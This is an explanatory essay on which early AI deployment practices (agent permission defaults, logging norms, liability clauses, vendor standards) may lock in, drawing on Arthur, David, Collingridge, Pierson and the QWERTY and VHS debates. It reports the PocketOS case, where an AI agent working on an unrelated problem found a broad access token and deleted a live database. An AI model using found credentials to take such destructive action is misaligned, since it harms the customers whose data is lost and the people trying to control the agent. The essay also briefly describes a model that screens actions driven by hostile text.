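# Which early AI deployment practices are likely to lock in, and for how long

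## What does it mean for an AI deployment practice to lock in?

An organisation that adopts AI has to decide how much the system may do without asking, what records to keep, who bears the loss if it causes harm, and which supplier's products to build on, all before anyone knows how well these choices will work. When people repeat such a choice, it becomes a deployment practice, whether it comes from a software setting, a contract, a rule or a habit. Some of these practices will be easy to drop in a year or two, but others may outlast the reasons for them because too much has come to depend on them. Economists call this kind of persistence path dependence or lock-in, and writers on the long-term future of AI use both terms more broadly.

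### Four choices on the first day

A company might give its programmers Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to take actions, such as editing files and running commands, as well as answering questions.

The company has to decide what the agent may do without a person's approval. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops and asks before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place and blocks those that go beyond the request or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. An agent's delegation default is what it may do when nobody has changed the settings. Anthropic now starts terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan, so a company that leaves the settings alone uses auto mode, possibly without having discussed it. An administrator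 can turn auto mode off for the whole organisation with a single setting. Customers who use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in Manual mode unless they choose otherwise.

Companies that keep the default settings record less of what their AI tools do. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring* guide, Claude Code exports no activity data to the company's own systems until someone turns the export on, and even then it leaves out the text of prompts and the exact commands unless an administrator enables those separately. These settings help shape the company's logging norm, or which AI actions it usually records, in what form, for how long, and who can see the records. A company that wants an audit log of every request can route its traffic through a gateway, a server between the programmers and the model. Anthropic recommends this, but sessions that pass through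 a gateway cannot use the HIPAA configuration, so a hospital would have to choose between the two.

Companies may settle who pays for harm simply by agreeing to a contract online. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* can take effect as soon as a customer consents to them electronically. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the clause on damages. The clause limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and lost data, with an exception set out elsewhere in the contract. Under that clause, a company that had paid $30,000 over the year could recover at most $30,000, however large the damage. The contract determines only part of the liability allocation, which is how losses are divided between the parties. Law and insurance determine the rest.

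The company also has to choose whether to get Claude directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The route affects billing, sign-in, which features work and how much control the company has later. For example, an Enterprise customer's online settings for which models employees may use do not apply to sessions that run through the other companies' clouds. As the company fits its budgets and security checks to one route, that route becomes a vendor standard for it, meaning a supplier's product or interface that others build their systems to fit.

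A case from April 2026 shows what such choices can lead to. PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses, kept its database with the cloud host Railway. An AI agent working on an unrelated problem found an access token on a PocketOS machine and used it to delete the live database. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered narrower tokens, but he concedes that the set-up process did not make it obvious which one to pick. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Deletions sent through the API took effect immediately, because the API had always run commands on arrival and customers' scripts relied on that. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, in eWeek,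 reports that PocketOS used a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reported that it had extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

That change took only days because Railway controlled the rule and presumably few customers' scripts needed deletions to be irreversible. The broad tokens are harder to change, because those already in customers' files keep their permissions until each customer replaces them, or until Railway cancels them and breaks whatever runs on them.

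### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that outcomes depend on the order of earlier events, and not only on present advantages and drawbacks. Claude Code offers a small example. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced auto mode in March, described a default under which every file write and command needed approval. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Suppose that in the spring one programmer on such a plan had written Manual into a personal settings file, while a colleague had relied on the default. The two would have worked the same way until the switch. Afterwards the colleague starts in auto mode and the first programmer still starts in Manual, though on some plans the first programmer is asked once whether to change.

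That programmer isn't locked in, since changing the setting takes seconds. Lock-in requires something that makes a practice hard to leave. This could be a switching cost, which is what a party must spend or give up to leave a practice or supplier, such as the labour of rewriting scripts and retraining staff. It could also be a network effect, the gain to each user from others using the same thing. If most software tools work with a certain agent interface, the next toolmaker has a reason to support it too. The economist Brian Arthur built a well-known model of how an early lead can grow in this way. The two call for different remedies. Money can overcome a switching cost, but a network effect can hold a group to a practice even when every member would pay to leave, because anyone who leaves alone loses the benefit of using what the others use.

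The most careful definition in the literature on AI comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which is concerned with features of humanity's long-run future. Under this definition, a feature locks in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty beforehand about how it will eventually turn out, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Suppose there are five plausible ways for the law to divide the cost of harm by AI agents, each with a 20% chance of prevailing in 2050. If a legislature passes a statute that raises the chance of one of them to 90%, the division of costs locked in when the statute passed.

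The three authors take these probabilities from an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and still treats things like the weather as chance. Ordinary learning therefore doesn't count as lock-in, as when a forecaster reads an old contract and becomes surer about the future.

They prefer this to the definition in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), on which lock-in happens when key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Whether a change is impossible depends on who is trying to make it and what options they have. But they admit that their own definition fails to distinguish a rash decision that nobody can now undo from the settled view of people who have thought hard and remain willing to reconsider.

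The philosopher William MacAskill regards their definition of lock-in as the best available but still finds the word awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that there is no sharp threshold for a "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction in it, so lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence. The word also misleads because it suggests a state that nobody can escape, whereas some of the cases he most wants to cover involve rulers who could change their society but never choose to. He therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have happened and that last a very long time. He also requires that they predictably change how good the future is likely to be.

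These definitions are used in arguments about whether advanced AI could keep institutions going indefinitely, over spans that run to millions of years. Permission settings and liability clauses need a more modest definition, in which a deployment practice is locked in when it is likely to persist because leaving it is costly or needs many parties to move together. This keeps MacAskill's point that lock-in comes in degrees. It also fixes the weakness that Finnveden and his co-authors concede, because it takes into account why the practice persists. Keeping a backup in a second building, for example, may last for forty years simply because it works, and that would not be lock-in. A rough test is whether people would keep the practice if leaving became free tomorrow and everyone could leave together. If they would, the practice is popular rather than locked in. Many practices will be a mixture,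 and it can be hard to tell how much of each, since people who have adapted to a practice tend to speak well of it.

Like MacAskill's unwilling rulers, though on a smaller scale, a supplier may be able to change a default tomorrow but decline to. That supplier is not locked in, but its customers may be.

### How long a practice lasts, and how long it stays open

A practice's persistence is how long it lasts once it is in place. This is easy to confuse with its window, the period in which people can still change it fairly easily, before others come to depend on it. The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* identifies when the range of outcomes narrows, but leaves open how long the result will last.

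A practice can become established quickly and still not last long. Claude Code's approve-everything default reached each user at installation, and the supplier later ended it for whole plans with a single decision. The petrol car took longer to become established, but its dominance has lasted for generations. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, took 1908 as a date when people could still have changed the design and use of cars without much trouble. By the time air pollution and leaded petrol were obvious problems, changing how cars were designed and used had become difficult.

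Confusing how long the window for changing a practice stays open with how long the practice will last leads to bad decisions about when to act. The case for acting before the evidence is in depends on the window being about to close and the practice being likely to last. If the practice will be gone in eighteen months, a poor choice matters only for that long, and a window that stays open for a decade leaves time to watch what happens before deciding.

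The window for changing a practice also differs from one party to the next. Railway could have changed its deletion rule in any earlier week, but PocketOS could not change it at all. A window can also reopen, as it did when the public loss of a customer's database made the change urgent, though it had been possible all along. A forecast that assumes every window closes steadily will therefore sometimes be too pessimistic.

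### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) uses the car to illustrate an argument that is now common in technology policy. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people need to know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they lack the knowledge, and by the time they have it, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge wrote of the early stage, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

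Collingridge argued that change gets harder mainly because technologies are interdependent, so altering one developed technology means altering the others that have grown up around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, puts more weight on the groups that gather around a technology and acquire an interest in its survival. The difference matters for AI because engineers can rewrite a script that depends on an old interface, but a profession or an industry that earns its living from a practice will argue against changing it.

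Since early prediction fails, Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this advice. They also list the features that Collingridge associated with inflexible technologies: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A permission setting has none of these, so on Collingridge's account it should be among the easier things to correct. Railway's 48-hour delay follows Collingridge's advice closely, because it does not depend on predicting which deletions will be mistakes.

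The philosopher Marvin Croy, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), objected that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have decided how much to spend on monitoring it. So the ignorance that is supposed to make flexibility valuable also makes it impossible to say how much flexibility is worth having. Collingridge replied that one can judge how flexible a system is by looking at the system alone, without forecasting what it will meet. That seems right, since a deletion with an undo period is clearly easier to correct than one without. But Croy's objection still holds when deciding whether the undo period is worth paying for, because that depends on how often deletions go wrong and how much they destroy.

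Croy answers the dilemma by arguing that ignorance comes in degrees. People in 1990 could foresee far more about the electric car than people in 1908 could about the petrol car, because they had eighty years of experience with a similar technology. AI agents are probably closer to the electric car, at least where they use older computer systems. Before the accident at PocketOS, Railway already had narrow tokens and gave people using its website time to undo a deletion. It knew about the danger but had not extended the protection to the route the agent took. In cases like that, the early half of the dilemma, that harms are hard to foresee, is weaker than Collingridge claimed, and the obstacle to acting early is inattention or expense.

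### What to ask of any practice

Four questions help estimate lock-in for a particular practice. The most basic is who can change it. Railway could rewrite its deletion rule on its own, and Anthropic could replace a default for whole plans. A supplier can also revise its standard contract, but changing a liability statute requires a legislature. The party that can change a practice is often not the party harmed by it, and then the ability to change it quickly does little to help those harmed.

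A practice is also harder to abandon when many parties must do so at the same time. The number of parties alone isn't enough to lock it in. Every Railway customer with an over-broad token has to replace it, which may take years, but each can do so without waiting for the others. By contrast, a toolmaker that abandons a shared interface before its customers do loses them, so practices of this kind can survive even when nearly everyone involved would prefer something else.

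One can also look at what people have built on the practice, including job descriptions and insurance policies as well as software. Collingridge calls this interdependence. It is the best guide to how much time remains before the practice locks in, but a rough one, because outsiders can't always see what depends on the practice. A supplier may learn which scripts relied on an old rule only when it changes the rule and the scripts fail.

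The remaining question is whether anything is lost for good while the practice lasts. A practice can seem harmless on the other three questions and still cause a permanent loss. For example, a company can start keeping detailed records of its agents' actions whenever it likes, without anyone's permission and at little expense, so its habit of not keeping them is hardly locked in. But if it starts in the second year, and no other record exists, it will never have a record of the first.

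## How can an early choice reinforce itself?

An early choice reinforces itself when each person who makes it gives the next person a reason to make it too. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) introduces the idea with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and no rule sets which side of the road to use. At first people drive on both sides. Once enough more drivers happen to use one side than the other, that side becomes safer, and soon everyone drives there. The winning side need not be the better one, and small payments to individual drivers probably wouldn't get them to switch. The final version of Arthur's model, published in 1989, has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

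### Two options and two kinds of adopter

In Arthur's model, many people each own an old machine. When it breaks, the owner replaces it with technology A or technology B and keeps that choice for good. Half of them, the R-adopters, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-adopters, prefer B. The payoff from a technology is a + r·n, where a is how well it suits that adopter to begin with, n is the number of people who have already chosen it, and r is how much each of them adds to the payoff. Earlier adopters might raise the payoff because they have exposed faults or because suppliers have built add-ons for them.

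Only the order in which adopters arrive is random. Each adopter knows the current payoffs and chooses the higher one. But an observer can't predict whose machine will break next, so to the observer, the next adopter is equally likely to be an R or an S.

Suppose the adopters are companies choosing between two formats for recording what their AI agents do. In an encyclopedia article on path dependence, the economic historian Douglas Puffert gives payoffs that fit this case, with nA and nB standing for the number of companies already using each format:

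| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| R-companies | 10 + 0.1·nA | 8 + 0.1·nB |
| S-companies | 8 + 0.1·nA | 10 + 0.1·nB |

At first each company chooses the format it prefers, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival. An S-company, which prefers B, chooses A when 8 + 0.1·nA is greater than 10 + 0.1·nB, which means A's lead (nA − nB) must be more than 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20. In general, the lead needed is the preference gap divided by r. For example, if 80 companies use A and fewer than 60 use B, S-companies choose A too. Every later arrival in the model then widens the lead. B can win in the same way.

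Chance matters this much only when preferences are closely balanced. By the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, A would win about 69% of the time if 51% of companies preferred it, and about 98% of the time if 55% did. The strength of preferences matters too. If R-companies had a preference gap of 3 and S-companies a gap of 1, B would need a lead of 30 to tip the market, while A would need a lead of 10, so A would win three times out of four.

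Some choices become less attractive as more people adopt them. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which costs more once the best dam sites are taken. In such cases an early lead tends to shrink, and the options share the market.

### A window counted in adoptions

After n tosses of a fair coin, the gap between heads and tails is typically about the square root of n. A gap of 20 therefore takes about 20², or 400, tosses to appear, and the log-format market tips after about 400 adoptions on average. Doubling r from 0.1 to 0.2 would halve the tipping lead to 10 and quarter the average wait to 100 adoptions. Halving the preference gap would have the same effect, and this may matter more for AI, since a company choosing a log format for the first time probably has no strong preference.

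The number of adoptions before a market tips varies widely around the average. With a tipping lead of 20, about a fifth of markets would tip within 150 adoptions, and about 6% would still not have tipped after 1,000.

These figures measure time in adoptions, not months or years. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), who extended Arthur's model with computer simulations in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, note that its time is "event time and not clock time". If one company a day chooses a log format, 400 adoptions take thirteen months, but at a hundred a day they take four days. A practice that spreads quickly can therefore leave little time to intervene, even if the feedback behind it is no stronger than usual. Anyone deciding when to intervene would do better to track how many companies have chosen, and how lopsided their choices are, than to pick a date.

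Adopters can also arrive in groups. If consultancies make the choice and each sets up five client companies in the same way, a lead of 20 companies is a lead of only four consultancies. The market then tips after about 16 consultancies, or 80 companies. A supplier that changes a default for whole plans, as Anthropic did with auto mode, can move far more users than that in one step.

After the market tips, reversing it gets more expensive. When A leads by 100, its larger following is worth an extra 10 to the next company. An S-company then needs a subsidy of 8 to choose B, an R-company needs 12, and both figures rise by 0.1 with each further company that chooses A. Arthur also warned that a government trying to keep two such options in balance is on a "razor-edge", because small subsidies achieve nothing and large ones drive out the option that was ahead.

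The gap of 2 and the gain of 0.1 are only illustrations. Forecasting a real AI practice would require measuring both and accounting for the model's assumptions, several of which are doubtful for AI.

### What the model assumes

Arthur's model assumes that adopters never switch. That assumption fits factory machinery better than a permission setting, which takes seconds to change. But easy switching doesn't necessarily prevent lock-in. Once format A was well ahead, even companies using format B would find it more useful, and if they could switch easily, they would add to its lead. Easy switching does make it simpler for everyone to leave A together, if somebody can organise it.

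The model also has no sellers who own a technology and can cut its price to win early adopters. This matters most when the option that starts ahead is worse in the long run. In a variant of the model that Puffert reproduces, everyone gets 10 + 0.1·n from A and 4 + 0.3·n from B, where n is the number of people who have already adopted that technology. The first adopter chooses A, which is worth 10 to them rather than 4, and so does everyone afterwards. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if those people had chosen it instead. A seller of B could prevent this by making up the difference for the first 20 adopters, at a total cost of about 63, after which B would be worth as much as A. If the seller waited until 50 people had chosen A, it would have to subsidize 37 adopters, at a total cost of about 207.

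Arthur's adopters see how many people have chosen each option, but they don't consider what later adopters will do. Arthur thought that expectations would usually make tipping more likely, because people who believe A will win, even for poor reasons, choose A and so make the belief come true. Foresight about quality could help the better option, because people who realise that B will overtake A have a reason to arrange to adopt B together. Arthur's followers and his critics disagree mainly about how often sellers and far-sighted buyers do this in practice.

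Lock-in in the model also depends on the gains from following others continuing to grow. Arthur noted that if they level off, two technologies can share a market indefinitely. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel tested what happens when the gains stop, using 500 simulated adopters. They replaced the two camps with a bell curve of preferences, so that most adopters leaned only slightly one way. Besides the general benefit of a large user base, they included the gain that users get from connecting with one another, as telephone owners do. They counted a market as locked in once its chance of returning to an even split fell below 0.01%. When they switched off the gains at that point, the shares drifted back towards half and half, and they concluded that lock-in cannot exist unless the gains continue.

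That result is partly built into the simulation. Preferences are symmetrical, so newcomers divide evenly once they no longer gain from following others. The simulation also tracks only what newcomers choose, not whether existing users would find it hard to leave. Even so, it suggests checking in a real case whether what first attracted people to a practice still attracts them. If a free converter let every analysis tool read both log formats, companies would gain little from using the popular one, and newcomers could choose on merit no matter how widely used it already was.

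In Arthur's two-camp version, a lead changes nobody's choice until it reaches the tipping point. With the bell curve, many adopters are close to indifferent, so a lead of one or two can sway some of them. Early choices may therefore matter more than in the two-camp version.

### Why a practice can outlive its parts

Arthur's model explains why newcomers follow a leader, but it assumes that earlier adopters don't switch. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David gives three conditions that together hold a whole system in place. He based them on the history of the typewriter keyboard, a case that his critics dispute. First, the system's parts have to fit one another, which he calls technical interrelatedness. Second, the system becomes cheaper or more useful to each user as more people adopt it. Third, people have made investments in it that they can't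 easily recover or use elsewhere, such as the months a typist spends learning a layout.

Puffert illustrates the conditions with railways. The most common gauge, or distance between the rails, comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes still use it. None of the original equipment built for that gauge is still running, so the equipment's durability alone can't explain why the gauge has lasted. Wheels and track rarely wear out at the same time, so a railway buys new wheels to fit the old track and later lays new track to fit the wheels. A railway also gains from using the same gauge as its neighbours, because their trains can then run on its lines.

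The same could happen with AI. A company may replace its AI model several times in two years and still keep the practices it built around the first one. This is because it replaces the model, the connected tools, the staff and the contracts at different times, so each new part has to fit the ones still in place.

David also noticed that some parts of a system become easier to change while others become harder. By the 1890s typewriter makers could alter a keyboard cheaply, but trained typists could not easily relearn one, so the makers adapted the machines to the typists. To find what will hold an AI practice in place, it therefore makes sense to start with the part that is slowest to change, which may well be people's skills rather than the software.

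AI practices probably differ a good deal in how well they meet David's conditions. Vendor standards meet them most clearly. An agent interface has to work with a company's other tools, and it becomes more useful with each toolmaker that supports it. A company that switches to another interface can't easily recover the work it put into connecting its tools to the first one.

An early choice of log format can reinforce itself, because logs have to suit the software that reads them, which gives companies a reason to use the same format. They have less reason to match each other on whether to keep logs or for how long, since those decisions need not depend on what other companies do.

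If letting AI agents act without approval becomes hard to reverse, the cause is more likely to be staffing than compatibility, since this default hardly has to work with other systems. A company that adopts it may stop employing people who know the work well enough to check it, and training replacements could take years.

An early choice about how contracts allocate liability can also reinforce itself. Once courts have interpreted a clause and insurers have priced it, the next company has a reason to copy it, because it knows roughly what the clause means and what it will cost.

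### Why politics may reinforce early choices more strongly

Some practices depend on legislation, liability allocation most of all. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that early choices reinforce themselves more strongly in politics than in markets. Arthur thought four things could make a technology self-reinforcing: high set-up costs, learning through use, gains from coordinating with others, and the wish to back the likely winner. Pierson finds all four in political parties, laws and public agencies.

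He then argues that a bad law is harder to correct than a bad product. A dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere, and a rival firm can profit by offering something better. But a law binds even people who dislike it, seldom has a competitor, and may have effects so slow and complicated that nobody can be sure it has failed. Paying early adopters is also a weaker remedy, because an investor can't patent a better institution and collect the gains later.

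Politicians also tend to think only as far as the next election, but the costs of changing course usually come before the benefits. Pierson quotes David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010", meaning the long-term finances of Social Security. Legislators may deliberately make a law hard to repeal, because their opponents could be in power next. A group that gains authority can also use it to change the rules in its favour, so a small early advantage may grow.

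A statute that limited what AI suppliers pay for harm would probably set off several of these mechanisms. Suppliers would know what they stood to lose from repeal and could organise to prevent it. The people who would gain from repeal would be scattered, and many would not know they had a stake in it because they had not yet been injured by an AI system.

Pierson argues that politics is stickier than markets by comparing how the two work, but he doesn't measure how long each takes to reverse a mistake. As one piece of evidence for persistence, he cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above that mark a century or more after their founding. But some of them may have lasted because their members valued them, which would not be lock-in.

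He also makes an important exception for cases where a government orders everyone to switch at once, as Britain did with the metric system. Switching was fairly cheap there, and the difficulty was getting people to do it together. A regulator could do the same for the format of AI logs if companies agreed that a common format would help but none wanted to go first. This is less likely to work for the division of liability, because somebody loses money whenever it changes.

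### When careful users stop checking

In Arthur's model, a practice becomes more rewarding as it spreads. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Angjelin Hila, 2026) considers full delegation, which gets worse as it spreads but which people keep up anyway. Full delegation means accepting an AI system's work with little or no checking. The alternative is to verify the work before using it.

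Hila modifies Arthur's equation so that the value of delegating, when n people do it, is:

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort needed to get them, and r·n is Arthur's term for the gain from doing what others do. Quality may rise at first, but it falls past some level of adoption because unchecked errors spread into work that other people rely on and users lose the ability to spot them.

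Suppose that users score each way of working by dividing quality by effort. Verifying produces work of quality 9 for 3 units of effort, a score of 3, while delegating produces quality 8 for 1 unit, a score of 8. Mass delegation then lowers the quality of delegated work to 4. Delegating still scores 4 against 3, even before adding the gain from doing what others do, so each user keeps delegating although the work is half as good as it was.

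This outcome depends heavily on the decision to divide quality by effort, which makes halving the effort worth as much as doubling the quality. That might be reasonable for routine emails, but it is much less so for an agent that can reach a live database, where the harm from one bad command can outweigh the effort saved by skipping a year of checks.

Hila describes the collective problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two analysts who use each other's reports could face this problem when deciding whether to check their AI's work. If both check, each gets a payoff of 3, and if neither does, each gets 2. If only one checks, that analyst gets 1 for doing the extra work and receiving unreliable reports, while the other gets 4 for saving time and still receiving reliable ones. Each analyst does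 better by not checking, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. So both stop checking and get 2, although each would get 3 if both checked.

Hila assumes this ranking of payoffs rather than deriving it from data. It would not hold if each analyst bore all the consequences of the errors they let through, or if the AI made so few errors that checking added almost nothing. The equation also makes quality depend on how many people delegate but not on improvements in the AI. Better models could postpone or prevent the decline, but they could also encourage people to give up checking sooner, which would leave fewer people able to catch the remaining errors.

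If the payoffs are as Hila assumes, careful users face pressure to delegate because they are slower than everyone else. Hila calls the result delegation lock-in but doesn't expect it to be permanent, since it could break down once errors multiply and nobody can tell good work from bad. A minority of users might also keep checking, or organisations might require staff to disclose their use of AI and show where their information came from.

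This argument is theoretical and has no field data behind it. Only measurements of what people actually approve can show whether they behave this way. But if Hila is right about the pressure, a supplier would achieve little just by restoring a stricter delegation default, because users competing with faster rivals would have a reason to switch it off.

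## Do the critics show that lock-in is rare?

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) is probably the best-known criticism of Arthur and David. Liebowitz and Margolis agree that an early choice can have lasting effects, but they doubt that markets often stay with a worse option when a worthwhile remedy was available. The evidence for their view shows that some of the famous cases were exaggerated and that better products often overcome a rival's early lead. This evidence comes mostly from products that buyers could compare and suppliers were eager to sell, so it is a weaker guide to practices that nobody buys or sells.

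### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. Suppose a thousand companies all ended up recording their AI agents' actions in format A when they could have used format B.

If the two formats are equally good, this is first-degree path dependence. A may have won by chance, and leaving it might now be expensive, but nobody is worse off for using it.

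Now suppose that, years later, people investigating AI accidents need details that only B can hold. If nobody could have known this when the companies chose, the result is second-degree path dependence. The companies may regret their choice, but it was the best they could make with what they knew, and switching may now cost more than B is worth.

Third-degree path dependence is a remediable inefficiency, meaning that a feasible and worthwhile improvement exists, or once existed, and people didn't make it. Perhaps most of the companies preferred B from the start, but each wrongly assumed that the others wanted A. Or perhaps they all know that B is worth the cost of switching, but stay with A because none of them will switch first. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a failure, because only then could somebody have done better with the knowledge and means available at the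 time.

Whether staying with A is a remediable inefficiency can depend on the cost of getting everyone to switch. Suppose B would be worth $30,000 more than A to each of the thousand companies, and converting would cost each of them $20,000. Switching together would gain them $10 million in total. Staying with A is a remediable inefficiency if someone could organise the switch for $2 million. But if organising it would cost $15 million, Liebowitz and Margolis would say the companies are right to stay.

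That is a sensible rule for a government deciding whether to step in. But the companies in the $15 million case are still locked in, since they would all leave if somebody arranged it for them. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves call first- and second-degree path dependence commonplace. They could therefore be right that avoidable failures are rare, even if many practices last for decades and leave their users worse off.

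The critics expect avoidable failures to be rare because each one is a chance to make money. In Arthur's example, one technology starts out worse than its rival but improves faster. With 100 adopters, it would give them a total payoff of 1,885, compared with 1,495 from the rival, so its owner can outbid the rival's owner for early adopters. For the worse technology to lock in, most buyers must consider only their own immediate payoff, and anyone who looks further ahead must fail to profit from doing so.

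This reasoning works only if somebody owns the better option or can otherwise charge for it. It also doesn't show how often real buyers and sellers behave like this, which is why both sides have spent so much effort on a few old products.

### The keyboard

In David's 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard, typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY machines first. Offices then bought the machines that typists knew, and learners trained on the machines that offices had. August Dvorak introduced a different layout in the 1930s, and David repeated a claim that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within about ten days. If that was true, every large office was passing up an easy profit by keeping QWERTY.

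*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. *Path Dependence*, a later encyclopedia entry (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998), traced most of the claims for Dvorak's layout to Dvorak's own writings. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak himself supervised the US Navy study that people often cite in the layout's favour, and Liebowitz and Margolis call that study "transparently rigged". The ergonomic studies they trust put the layout's advantage at 2% to 6% at most.

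Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's main conclusion, that retraining typists would cost more than it gained, though he also reports a higher estimate of the Dvorak keyboard's advantage, about 10%, from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. But he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's explanation of how QWERTY won. They argued that makers of rival keyboards could have offered typing lessons with their machines, but didn't show that any did while QWERTY was becoming the standard.

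In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) explain that early typewriters printed with metal bars hanging in a ring, and neighbouring bars tended to jam when struck in succession. The designers therefore put letters side by side in the ring only if they rarely occur together in English. Typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would have struck neighbouring bars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was close to the best possible design for that machine, and they conclude that it was not an accident of history.

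They also think something other than path dependence may explain why QWERTY has survived, but their finding fits part of David's argument well. Computers have no typebars to jam, so the layout has outlived the problem it solved. Anyone can now change a computer's layout in its settings, which suggests that people stay with QWERTY mostly because they have learned to type on it. The keyboard is poor evidence that markets make large avoidable mistakes, but it is still a good example of a practice that has lasted about 150 years after a choice made for one early machine.

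### Videocassettes

The other famous story is that VHS beat a better format, Betamax. Sony started selling Betamax in April 1975, with tapes that recorded for one hour. VHS machines reached American shops two years later and could record for four hours, enough for a football game. Within months they were outselling Betamax in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. The VHS picture was not obviously worse either. Liebowitz and Margolis cite four comparisons by the magazine *Consumer Reports*. VHS won two, Betamax won one and one was a tie.

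VHS overtook the format with the head start partly because it offered longer recording, which buyers cared about. But as Puffert explains, later research also found the kind of feedback that Arthur described. Manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it. When video rental took off, shops stocked more films on VHS, which gave new buyers another reason to choose it. Once VHS was ahead, this feedback helped it take nearly the whole market.

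### Can players escape a worse platform?

Competitions between old products are hard to use as evidence, because each happened only once and people still disagree about which product was better. Hossain and Morgan (2009) avoided both problems in *The Quest for QWERTY* by using a laboratory game in which they decided which platform was better and could repeat the contest many times.

*Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014), a later rerun of the game with the original software, describes how it works. Each market has four players, two of each type, much like two buyers and two sellers. Each player chooses one of two platforms, and earns more if players of the opposite type choose it too and less if the other player of the same type does. Only one platform is open for the first five rounds, and players can choose either one for the next ten.

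In one version, after entry fees, each player earns 9 if all four choose platform A and 7 if all four choose platform B. Someone who uses a platform alone earns 1. If everyone is on B, nobody wants to be the first to leave, although all four would be better off on A. A network effect ought to trap people in this situation.

Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* quotes Hossain and Morgan's summary of sixty runs, in which players never got stuck on the worse platform, even when it had a substantial head start. The two economists were also struck by how few modern examples there were of a worse platform winning, according to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university.

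Heggedal and Helland got much the same result with Norwegian students. In the version described above, the better platform's share stayed above 80% after some early confusion. They then raised a single payoff from 8 to 19. It went to a buyer who was the only buyer on the worse platform, B, with both sellers, while the other buyer was on A.

In theory this should have made no difference. The arrangement can't last, because the other buyer earns 1 alone on A and would get 7 by moving to B, and it gives no one a reason to leave A once all four are there. Yet the better platform's share stayed below 30% in all ten rounds. Players in a second version of the game also failed to coordinate on the better platform. Heggedal and Helland also found that giving the worse platform a head start made players less likely to settle on the better one later.

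Their explanation is that players tend to repeat whatever has paid well before, without working out where it will lead. Similarly, the first company to sell tools for a weak AI agent interface might do very well for a while because it has no competitors there, and others might follow because they see it doing well. Hossain and Morgan showed that people can escape a worse platform, but whether they do seems to depend on details that nobody would think to check in a real market.

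Both experiments also leave out switching costs, which can hold a practice in place just as network effects can. Players choose afresh in every round, with no old scripts to rewrite or staff to retrain. And four players who see the results of every round can coordinate far more easily than a thousand companies. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin, 2016), an experiment with irreversible choices, players readily followed others to a new platform but were more reluctant to go first than theory predicted.

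### Does the better software win?

In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) studied 19 categories of computer products, mostly software, in the 1980s and 1990s. Two trained raters scored quality from 2 to 10 based on the wording of reviews in magazines such as *PC Magazine* and *Macworld*. Tellis and colleagues then checked whether changes in quality came before changes in market share.

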